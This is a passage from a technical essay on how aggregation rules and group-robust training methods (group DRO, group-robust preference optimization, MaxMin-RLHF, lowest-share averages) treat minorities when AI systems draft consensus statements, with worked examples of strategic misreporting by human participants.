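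Real minorities may hold views further from everyone else's than simulated minorities do. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) reviews 1,980 simulated discussions among five language models and reports that the groups began with only about a third of the diversity of human citizens' assemblies. Chooi and colleagues gave each simulated voter a detailed persona, which may have increased diversity, but Flechtner found that personas didn't make the models deliberate as people do.

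The drafting may also work less well for minorities in larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising opinions about ten questions, with 300 Americans answering each one. The summaries systematically under-represented minority views. A smaller model scored the summaries, having been trained on ratings from people who had compared summaries with their own opinions. Its scores correlated with people's judgments at only about 0.48, though that was more than twice the correlation for the best general-purpose model tested. The models wrote the summaries in a single step, without the Habermas Machine's special training, voting or critiques, so the result doesn't apply directly to that system.

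### Whether agreement helps the minority

Other critics question whether a minority benefits from a statement that everyone can endorse. A critique in Communications of the ACM argues that disagreement and emotional reactions help people understand each other's values, and that optimising a text for agreement leaves these out. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's related argument that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the machine is named, never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. According to the same review, Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the choice of optimisation target, training data and aggregation method already builds in a view of what deliberation is for.

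Flechtner offers a way to test part of this. For the Deliberative Reason Index, people rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. The index then measures how well the similarity of each pair's ratings matches the similarity of their rankings. Two people who disagree about both can still score well, because their disagreement makes sense to an observer who knows their reasons. A group that agrees on a policy for unrelated reasons scores badly. The Habermas Machine experiments measured endorsement and changes of position, but these measures can't distinguish a shared understanding from a wording that each side interprets differently.

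Tessler, Bakker and their co-authors reply to some of this in the 2024 paper. They argue that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they still disagree with parts of it, and that the statement can describe a range of opinions. This is a reasonable defence of the machine, but it makes high endorsement harder to interpret, because a member of M may endorse a statement out of respect for the process even if the statement contains nothing they wanted.

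### Exaggeration under the average

The discussion so far assumes that participants report their real opinions. But those who want a particular statement to win may exaggerate how much they dislike the other statements, or reject compromises they would actually accept.

When scores are limited to between 0 and 1, a small minority gains little by exaggerating under the average objective. If all six members of M reported an approval of 0 for statement 1 and 1 for statement 2, the gap between the two averages would shrink from 0.126 to 0.093, and statement 1 would still win. If everyone exaggerated this way, each person would effectively cast one vote for their favourite, and statement 1 would win by 94 to 6.

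If everyone exaggerates, a minority can therefore lose the one advantage the average gives it, which is that strong feelings count for more. Suppose 60 people prefer one statement by 0.1 and 40 prefer another by 0.5. The average favours the 40 if people are honest, but the 60 if everyone exaggerates.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a more extreme version of this with a different kind of averaging. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars. Other researchers had proposed describing each person's preferences as a vector of weights on features of the outcome, such as the number of people saved, and averaging these vectors to get a policy for the car.

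Feffer and his co-authors analyse a population with two groups, each with a single shared preference vector. A minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population (not the inequality aversion from before), and $\varphi$ is the angle between the two groups' vectors. The groups disagree about a fraction $\varphi/180°$ of randomly drawn pairs of outcomes. If both groups are honest, their model implies that the minority wins a share $\psi/\varphi$ of these disputes, where $\psi$ is the angle between the averaged vector and the majority's:

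$$\tan\psi=\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}.$$

For three sizes of minority, this gives:

| Minority's share of the population | Disputes won if the groups disagree on half of all pairs | Disputes won if they disagree on five-sixths |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 37.4% | 25.5% |

The minority always wins less than its proportional share. The shortfall grows as the groups' preferences diverge, which is when the minority most needs protection from the majority.

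Strategic reporting makes this worse. If the minority exaggerates, it pulls the averaged vector to one side. The majority can then misreport in the opposite direction by exactly enough to bring the average back to its own true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, a pair of reports from which neither group would gain by deviating, the majority wins every dispute. Such an equilibrium exists when

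$$\varphi<180°-\arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

For a 6% minority, an equilibrium exists at every angle up to about 176°, so there is almost always one. For a 40% minority, the limit is about 138°, and beyond it the two groups could keep changing their reports indefinitely.

The model assumes that people know the groups' relative sizes and the direction of the averaged vector, and that everyone within a group wants the same thing. A system that averages approval of finished statements works differently, and its participants usually know much less. But the basic mechanism doesn't depend on those details. If both sides can exaggerate, the larger side can usually exaggerate more.

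A single person can also do great damage under an average if the scale has no tight limit. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example in which one person claims to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody, and a training method then chooses an option that is almost worthless to everyone else. This is possible because the example lets one person claim as strong a preference as all the others combined. On a scale from 0 to 1, by contrast, one participant in 100 can move an average by at most 0.01.

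### Holding out under the egalitarian rules

Under the worst-off-individual objective, one person's exaggeration can change the winner, as in the three-person example. Here, any member of M could make statement 2 win by reporting an approval of 0.04 for statement 1 instead of 0.10. If everyone exaggerated fully, both statements would have a minimum of zero. Under leximin, the statement with fewer zeros would then win. That would be statement 1, with only six, so the result would again be the same as a majority vote.

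Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF, a method for training a model to maximise the lowest reward, has the same weakness. In their example, one of two people misreports and raises their own reward from 0.5 to 0.75, while the honest person's reward falls from 0.5 to 0.375. False and sincere low scores look the same under the rule, so a designer who discounts suspiciously low scores will sometimes discount the people the rule is supposed to protect.

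Under the worst-off-group objective, a minority's power to block a statement by understating its approval depends on how people are divided into groups. When M is part of the second cluster, all six members could claim zero approval for statement 1 and still lose, by 0.591 to 0.595. If M is its own group instead, it wins without misreporting. To overturn that result, at least 29 of the 34 people in bloc B would have to coordinate and claim zero approval for statement 2, pushing that statement's lowest group average below 0.10.

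M therefore has more to gain from becoming its own group than from exaggerating within bloc B. On Polis, its members might try voting alike on other statements so that the algorithm separates them from bloc B. A larger bloc could split off a few of its own members in the same way, although the smoothing limits how much a very small group can affect the score.

The Habermas Machine's use of rankings stops people from claiming that their preferences are stronger than anyone else's, but people still have an incentive to mislead. The reward model predicts rankings from free text, so someone can write a more extreme opinion than they hold. The critique round may even encourage people to withhold agreement, since revisions tended to move towards the minority that had objected to the first statement. Participants in the experiments had little reason to try either tactic, because nothing depended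 on the final text. The 2024 paper warns that participants must be willing to contribute in good faith.

### The price of honest reporting

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) cites a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that no reasonable voting rule completely removes these incentives to misreport. People may find it harder to manipulate a vote if they don't know how others will vote, but a designer can't count on this. Participants who write their opinions before seeing any drafts, as in the DeepMind systems, at least have less information to use for manipulation.

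*Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) gives a more specific result for egalitarian rules. It studies groups that must accept or reject each of several logically connected propositions, where each person wants the outcome to match their own judgments on as many propositions as possible. It proves that if a rule always does the best it can for the worst-off person, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their judgments, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

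Strategyproof rules exist, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategyproof training method can, in the worst case, achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare with $k$ people. They propose using the median of people's estimated preferences, which is nearly strategyproof and performs well under some further assumptions.

Someone who wants to move a group's median rating closer to their own can't do so by exaggerating, because a person already below the median doesn't change it by going lower. For the same reason, a small minority has almost no influence on the median. In the 100-person example, the median approval is 0.80 for statement 1 and 0.60 for statement 2, whatever M's members report. In Feffer and colleagues' model, taking the median of each weight likewise lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone is honest.

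Another option is to choose one participant at random and follow that person's preferences. Nobody would have a reason to lie about their preferences, and each group's chance of getting its way would be proportional to its size. M would therefore have a 6% chance of getting statement 2 and a 94% chance of getting a statement for which its members' approval is 0.10.

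## Training language models for the worst-off group

In the projects described so far, the group rule was only used to choose among finished texts, so it couldn't help a group if none of the drafts suited its members. Developers can also build the rule into training, which changes what the model writes. Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs fit the data badly. Under the average objective, developers look for the model with the lowest average loss, while under the worst-off-group objective they look for the model whose highest group loss is lowest.

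### Group DRO

Training that minimises the highest group loss is called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. It comes from research on classifiers, where the groups were types of example rather than types of people. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A model that relies on the background can therefore have a low average loss and still fail on waterbirds on land.

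Group DRO looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal G}\ L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. The model doesn't receive the group label when it classifies a new picture.

With standard settings, this made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. Large neural networks can memorise their training data, and once every training loss is near zero, the highest group loss is near zero too, however badly the model does on new examples from that group. Group DRO became clearly better only with strong regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues used either a heavy penalty on large parameters or early stopping, which means ending training after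 a few passes through the data. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group:

| Dataset and regularisation | Trained on average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, heavy penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photos, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photos, heavy penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Contradictions between sentences, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
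| Contradictions between sentences, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, the heavy penalty made the ordinary model perform worse on the worst group. Whether training minimises the average loss or the worst group's loss matters only when a model can't fit everything and has to trade one group off against another. Under strong regularisation, group DRO changed average accuracy by at most 2.8 points.

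Giving small groups a fixed extra weight is simpler but less reliable, because small groups are not always the hardest to learn. On the sentence dataset, this method produced a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below that of ordinary training.

Low losses can also be a problem for models that have finished their main training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied group DRO to such classifiers, and average accuracy across the groups rose noticeably on most datasets. But low starting losses probably limited the gains, because training changes a model's parameters little when the loss is already low. On one artificial dataset, group DRO corrected about half of the misclassified minority examples, but accuracy fell for the majority groups.

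### Group-robust preference optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to language models trained on human preferences. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model on people's comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. The paper builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model.

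Each training item consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that someone preferred and a response $y^-$ that they rejected. DPO compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a frozen copy of the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

This is positive if training has raised the probability of the preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. The loss for a group with $N_g$ comparisons is

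$$L_g(\pi)=-\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{\text{group } g}\log\sigma(\beta h),$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed positive constant. Before training, $h$ is 0 and every group's loss is 0.69, the same as for guessing at random.

Group-robust preference optimization minimises the highest of these losses. A maximum is the same as a weighted average with all the weight on the largest item, so the problem can be written as

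$$\min_\pi\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{g} w_g\,L_g(\pi),$$

with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. This turns training into a game in which one player adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss and the other adjusts the weights to raise it. The algorithm alternates between them:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset. Let $g$ be its group and $\ell$ its loss.
2. Multiply $w_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell N/N_g}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $N$ is the total number of comparisons. The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for the fact that small groups come up less often.
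3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to lower the loss on this comparison, by an amount proportional to $w_gN/N_g$.

A simplified version, which updates both groups at once from their average losses, shows how the weights move. Suppose that two groups start with equal weights, that their losses are 0.9 and 0.5, and that the step size is 1. The new weights are

$$\frac{0.5e^{0.9}}{0.5e^{0.9}+0.5e^{0.5}}\approx0.60\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.5e^{0.5}}{0.5e^{0.9}+0.5e^{0.5}}\approx0.40.$$

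If the losses stayed the same, the first group's weight would be 0.69 after a second round and 0.98 after ten. In practice, the extra weight should lower that group's loss. Because the weights reflect accumulated losses, a group that has caught up keeps its extra weight until another group has had the higher loss for a while.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that, after $T$ training steps, the average of the models produced so far has a worst-group loss that exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt T$. The proof requires a convex loss, which they get by training only the last layer, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole model.

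They acknowledge that pure min-max training may be too conservative, and suggest mixing it with the average:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_gL_g(\pi)+\chi\max_gL_g(\pi).$$

Here $\mu_g$ are fixed group weights, and $\chi$ ranges from 0 for the average to 1 for the worst case. In the two-group example, with equal fixed weights and $\chi=0.5$, the mixed loss is 0.8, halfway between the average of 0.7 and the maximum of 0.9. With these settings, neither group's weight can fall below a quarter. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

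They abbreviate their method to GRPO, which more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning method. In that method, a "group" is a batch of responses that the model generates for one prompt, not a group of people. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that the method biases training towards dominant preferences because it treats all samples as interchangeable when it normalises rewards. Their variant normalises each reward against past rewards from the same preference group.

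### Survey answers from five countries

For their main test, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on a dataset of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions about subjects such as politics, religion and technology. The groups were Nigeria (572 items), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country and asked for the best response. The country's most popular answer was the preferred response, and a randomly chosen alternative was the rejected one.

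The paper replaces the DPO loss with a squared version, $(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, which gives the gap $h$ a target instead of always rewarding a larger one. With $\beta$ set to 0.01, the target was 50 and every group started with a loss of 2,500, so a step size of only $5\times10^{-7}$ was enough to move the weights. Averaged over five runs, group-robust training gave the worst country a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary training with the same loss function, and it reduced the differences between countries. The paper shows these results in charts without stating the values.

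The algorithm put more weight on groups 2 and 5. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, which both had more data than India or China. The starting model already did worst on these two groups, probably because their answers were harder to predict. Weighting countries inversely to their amount of data would have favoured China and India instead.

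The evidence is fairly thin because the test sets were small. Ramesh and colleagues kept a tenth of the data for testing, about 31 items for China and 71 for Japan, so an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of roughly eight points for China and five for Japan. The way they built the pairs also limits what the model could learn about each country, because an answer chosen by 51% of Egyptians becomes Egypt's preferred response just as one chosen by 95% would. Minority views within the worst-off country therefore have no influence on the training, which protects only the majority view there.

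In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, group-robust training again did best for the worst group. But when the groups differed only in size, weighting groups by inverse size did nearly as well. Ramesh and colleagues say their method offers no significant advantage when groups are equal in size and difficulty.

### Learning the groups from preference data

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) doesn't require group labels. It fixes the number of groups and keeps one reward model for each. It then alternates between assigning each person to the reward model that makes their choices most probable and retraining each model on the choices of the people assigned to it. This works much like the clustering in Polis, with reward models in place of cluster centres.

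They then train one language model for everybody, aiming for

$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward that group $g$'s reward model gives to the language model's responses. The second penalizes the language model for moving away from the starting model. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that reward.

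Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on simulated people, using GPT-4 to make choices according to instructions about what to prefer. With 60 people in two equal groups, the algorithm had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. They also trained a single reward model for both groups, instead of separate ones, and varied the groups' sizes. When the groups were equal, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

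They repeated the whole procedure with three pairs of groups. GPT-4 then judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answer to the original model's, using 50 prompts:

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10-to-1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
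| Third | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison because MaxMin-RLHF's own reward models were apparently trained on equal groups. The method looks very good in the last column, but its advantage in the middle column ranges from 0.8 to 8 points. A win rate based on 50 prompts has a standard error of about seven points, so most of these differences could be chance.

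Small worst-group gains can be misleading even in larger studies. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments. The best prompt raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points they would expect from picking the highest-scoring of 36 equally good prompts. The worst-group figure can also hide real progress. In a test with six languages, one prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, initially the worst, by 6.1 points, but worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points because German then had the lowest accuracy. They studied prompts rather than training, but papers on training calculate the same minimum across groups. A table of results for every group would avoid much of the confusion.

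MaxMin-RLHF also has the scale problem that affects the minimum over individuals. Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a group whose rewards happen to be high may never count as the worst off. One advantage of Ramesh and colleagues' approach is that it uses a loss, which has no such arbitrary constant.

### What averaging does to minorities

These methods assume that ordinary training neglects minorities, which is often true but depends on which responses people compare. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data, a single reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 60 people rank three responses A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. A beats each alternative with 60% of people, so its score is 0.6. B beats A with 40% and C with everyone, so its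 score is 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks B, the compromise, first, even though a majority prefers A. It would rank A first if people compared only A and B.

Halpern and colleagues add that this favours responses with broad, moderate support, which may be bland. Such support is close to what a consensus statement needs, which may partly explain why simple averaging has done fairly well in the experiments on generated statements.

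In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) used 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters, divided into groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model matched 56.2% of the choices in the best-served group and 40.3% in the worst-served. Using a separate reward model for each of three automatically detected clusters raised the overall match rate from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

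The paper's three groups had 20 raters each, so there was no majority, although the paper attributes the gap to the majority's dominance. The experiment shows that a single reward model fits conflicting tastes badly, which is a different problem. The improvement in overall agreement is too large to be chance, but the narrowing of the gap is less certain because the test set had only about 80 comparisons per group.

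### High loss and low approval

A group's loss measures how well the model predicts its members' choices, which is not the same as how much they like what the model writes. Suppose that two groups compare the same two drafts:

| | Approval of draft 1 | Approval of draft 2 | Choose draft 2 | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.10 | 0.30 | Always | 0 |
| Group B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 60% of the time | 0.67 |

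Group A dislikes both drafts but clearly prefers draft 2, so a model can predict its choices perfectly. Group B likes both and is nearly indifferent, so no model can get the loss on group B below 0.67. Min-max training therefore concentrates on group B, while the worst-off-group objective would concentrate on group A. The model's predicted probability that group A picks draft 2 could fall from nearly 100% to 51% before the loss on group A exceeded the loss on group B.

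Group B's choices would look the same if its members had been careless, or if 60% of them strongly preferred draft 2 and 40% strongly preferred draft 1. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) demonstrates the effect of careless ratings with classifiers. It used two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, and flipped a fifth of the labels in one of the large groups. Group DRO then trained only on the group with the flipped labels, and not on the small group, whose labels were correct.

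*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) discusses one remedy, minimising the worst regret instead of the worst loss. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve for it. Groups A and B would both have zero regret under a model that predicted their choices as well as possible, so training would no longer put all the weight on B. But a developer has to estimate each group's lowest achievable loss, which is difficult for small groups. And group A's regret would be zero even though its members like neither draft.

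In simulations by Ramesh and colleagues, reducing a group's loss did not always make the group more satisfied. In two of their additional set-ups, the squared version of their method reduced the worst group's loss but chose responses that were worse for that group, by its true rewards, than those chosen by ordinary training. They attribute this to overfitting. The version with the DPO loss did not have this problem.

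Some of the missing information may be recoverable from how consistently people choose. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that standard training treats every preference as equally strong, and instead uses the consistency of people's choices to estimate a distribution of strengths. It reports that this preserves subgroup preferences better, with similar overall performance. But even a perfect measure of how much someone prefers one draft to another wouldn't show whether they approve of either. For a consensus statement, training on ratings of agreement, like those the DeepMind researchers collected, would be safer than training on comparisons alone.

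### One answer per group or one text for all

The biggest obstacle to using group-robust preference optimization for consensus statements is that its prompts identify the group being answered, so a prompt that names Egypt can get one answer and a prompt that names Japan another. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, if the model is flexible enough, the policy that is best for the worst-off group is the same as the one ordinary training would find. Each group gets its own answer, so improving one group's answer doesn't make the others' answers worse. Optimizing for the worst-off group changes the result in their experiments only because all groups share one model with limited capacity and data.

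Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example of how much average utility can rise when different users can get different responses. Two types of user are equally common. One has utility 1 for response A and 0 for response B, and the other has the reverse. Average utility is ½ if everyone must get the same response, or the same lottery over the two, and 1 if each type gets its favourite. A consensus statement falls under the first case because it is by definition the same for everyone.

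Brodkey and colleagues use the freedom to give every group a guarantee of its own. They measure distortion, which is the welfare a group would get from the best fixed lottery over responses, divided by the welfare it gets from the trained model. A distortion of 1 means that the group has lost nothing. Their algorithm learns from one comparison per person, allows groups to overlap, and limits the distortion in every group at once. With enough data, the limit is

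$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1},$$

where $\beta$ now measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. If someone who values two responses at 1 and 0 picks the better one 88% of the time ($\beta=2$), the limit is 1.3. If they virtually always do ($\beta=10$), it is 5. More reliable choices make the guarantee weaker, because someone who always picks the better response gives no clue about how much better it is.

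In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same lottery. Brodkey and colleagues point out that their guarantee concerns welfare and holds for every group, whereas Ramesh and colleagues only minimise the largest training loss. But the guarantee relies on giving different groups different answers, so it doesn't carry over to a shared text either.

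MaxMin-RLHF comes closer, since it trains one model without telling it whom it is addressing. The remaining difference is that its minimum applies to averages over many prompts. Suppose that two models each write statements on two questions for groups A and B:

| | Question 1 (A, B) | Question 2 (A, B) | Lowest group average over both questions | Lowest group approval of any statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
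| Model 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Training on the minimum of the averages favours model 1, which gives each group the statement it wants on one question but produces no consensus statement on either. To get model 2, the developer has to take the minimum for each question first, then average the minimums.

*MINT* (2026) offers a way to do this, although it was designed to balance several objectives rather than groups of people. It generates several candidate responses to each prompt, ranks them by their lowest score on any objective, and trains the model with DPO on pairs drawn from that ranking. A developer could replace the objectives with group averages of predicted approval. The model would then learn to write drafts like those the group rule would select. This approach keeps the selection rule's weaknesses, including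 errors in predicted approval. *MINT* also describes its method as a targeted remedy, not a universal improvement.

A trained model also has to handle new participants and new questions, and group DRO helps little with either. *TPO* (2026) notes that MaxMin-RLHF and group-robust preference optimization account for changes in the mix of groups but treat the preferences within each group as fixed. Re-ranking finished drafts using predictions for the current participants would therefore still be worthwhile after training.

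### Groups of one person

In principle, a developer could make every participant a separate group and train for the worst-off individual. The first difficulty is that each person provides little data. The smallest country in the survey experiment had 309 items, while each participant in the 2022 DeepMind study rated six statements. A large model can memorise so few ratings, and its training loss for a person is then a poor guide to how well it would serve them on a new question. Sagawa and colleagues saw a milder form of this in Waterbirds. Even with a heavy penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group.

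They reduced the problem by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss during training, where $C$ is a constant the developer tunes and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. Smaller groups get a larger addition, so training gives them more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With one example per group, every group would get the same addition, so the correction would have no effect.

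Single-person groups also make the weights unstable. If 1,000 people supply equally many comparisons, the algorithm multiplies each loss by 1,000 before updating the person's weight. With a step size of 0.01 and an untrained model, drawing one of a person's comparisons would raise that person's weight from a thousandth to about a half. With five equal groups, the same draw would raise the group's weight by less than 4%. A much smaller step size would prevent these jumps but slow training. The convergence proof by Ramesh and colleagues bounds the number of steps needed. One of the bound's two terms grows with $K^2\log K$ for $K$ equal groups, making it about 170,000 times larger for 1,000 groups than for five. This is a worst-case bound, and real training may need far fewer steps.

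The guarantee from Brodkey and colleagues has a similar limit. Its error depends on the expected number of sampled people in a group, so a group that makes up 1% of the population needs a sample ten times as large as one that makes up 10% for the same error. For a group of one, the expected number can never exceed one. A model that has learned to serve a particular participant by name also cannot use that name to serve someone who joins later. Training methods that protect every sufficiently large set of people, without naming any, avoid some of these difficulties.

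Developers can more easily give priority to individuals when they collect the data. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who fills in most preference labels with a language model's guesses and can ask people about only some of them. Each person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for their preferences. The method repeatedly collects the label that would most increase a welfare function of these utilities. This function belongs to the same family as the isoelastic formula. With the setting Ding and colleagues use to favour poorly represented people, an equal improvement counts 2.7 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.6 as for someone with a utility of 0.8. They prove that stronger settings eventually lead to the allocation that is best for the worst-represented individual.

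In their experiments with extra weight on a designated group as well as on poorly represented people, obtaining a fifth of the correct labels closed 75–86% of the gap between training entirely on guesses and training entirely on correct labels. The people in these experiments were synthetic, so the "human" labels came from a dataset.

Utility here measures how accurately the model represents a person's wishes, so someone whose wishes it predicts perfectly and then ignores would have a utility of 1. But the worst-off-individual objective lacks accurate predictions more than anything else, and asking the participants whose wishes the model predicts least reliably would improve the choice of statement more than asking people at random.

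## Protecting every sizeable coalition without naming groups

The group rule protects only the groups in its partition. Two other rules protect every coalition above a certain size, so nobody has to decide beforehand which groups matter. One averages the lowest approval scores, and the other gives each coalition vetoes in proportion to its size.

### Averaging the lowest scores

Sort the participants' approvals of statement $s$ from lowest to highest and call them $u_{(1)}(s),u_{(2)}(s),\dots,u_{(n)}(s)$. The lowest-share objective picks the statement with the highest average over the $k$ least satisfied participants:

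$$L_k(s)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_{(j)}(s).$$

This number is also the worst average approval in any coalition $C$ of at least $k$ people:

$$L_k(s)=\min_{|C|\ge k}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}u_i(s).$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. The $k$ least satisfied participants are themselves a coalition of size $k$, so the minimum can't be higher than $L_k(s)$.
2. Take any coalition with $c\ge k$ members. Its least satisfied member scores at least $u_{(1)}(s)$, its second least satisfied at least $u_{(2)}(s)$, and so on. The coalition's average is therefore at least $L_c(s)$.
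3. $L_c(s)$ is at least $L_k(s)$, because going from $k$ people to $c$ only adds people whose scores are no lower than those already counted. So no coalition of $k$ or more people has an average below $L_k(s)$.

If $k$ is a tenth of the participants and a statement scores 0.5, every coalition of at least $k$ people gives it an average approval of at least 0.5. The coalition could be an age group, a cluster found by Polis, or people who share a grievance that no organiser thought to ask about.

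In the earlier 100-person example, the six members of M reject statement 1, while the lone dissenter D dislikes both statements and likes statement 2 least. The result depends on how many people the rule counts:

| Least satisfied people counted | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Statement 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Statement 2 |
| 10 | 0.285 | 0.515 | Statement 2 |
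| 33 | 0.574 | 0.574 | Tie |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.59 | Statement 1 |

With $k=1$ the rule is the worst-off-individual objective, and with $k=100$ it is the average. Statement 2 wins for every $k$ from 2 to 32, even though no one has identified M. D's very low score still counts, but only as one of ten scores.

M has fewer than ten members, so the guarantee doesn't cover it directly. But a score of 0.515 over ten people ensures that M's average is at least 0.19, since the other four people in a coalition of ten can't score above 1. The same score ensures nothing for a single person. A smaller share would protect smaller minorities, but it would bring the rule closer to the minimum and its problems.

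Prediction error is one of those problems, and averaging ten scores helps a good deal. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation for 100 people, with each objection again worth two standard deviations, the approximate chances of picking the better statement, B, are:

| | Minimum | Lowest 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person objects to A | 62% | 61% | 56% |
| Six people object to A | 88% | 93% | 80% |
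| Everyone mildly prefers B | 80% | 97% | over 99% |

The lowest-10% objective does best when six people object, the kind of case it is meant for, and loses little in the other two cases.

If the participants are a sample from a larger public, estimating the measure for a smaller share also requires more data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which uses the same measure to protect subgroups of an AI system's users, shows that the worst-case sample size is inversely proportional to the share. Estimating the lowest 1% as precisely as the lowest 10% can therefore take ten times as many people.

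### Where the lowest share goes wrong

The rule needs graded scores. With yes-or-no votes, any statement that at least 10% of participants reject has a lowest-10% average of zero, and the rest are ranked by overall approval. On a platform like Polis, the rule would therefore produce many ties and otherwise give the same ranking as the average.

It is also fairly easy to manipulate. In the 100-person example, if four of the 94 people who prefer statement 1 claimed zero approval of statement 2, the lowest-10% average for statement 2 would fall from 0.515 to 0.28, just below statement 1's 0.285.

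The least satisfied people may have nothing in common. Suppose five of the ten people who most dislike a statement on speed limits think it too strict, and the other five think it too lenient. Their average satisfaction is low, but no revision would please both halves, and neither half is a group that anyone could consult. The people in the lowest ten also change from statement to statement. In the example, D and the members of M are among the lowest ten for both statements, but the other three are members of bloc B for statement 1 and could be anyone in either bloc for statement 2.

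### Training without group labels

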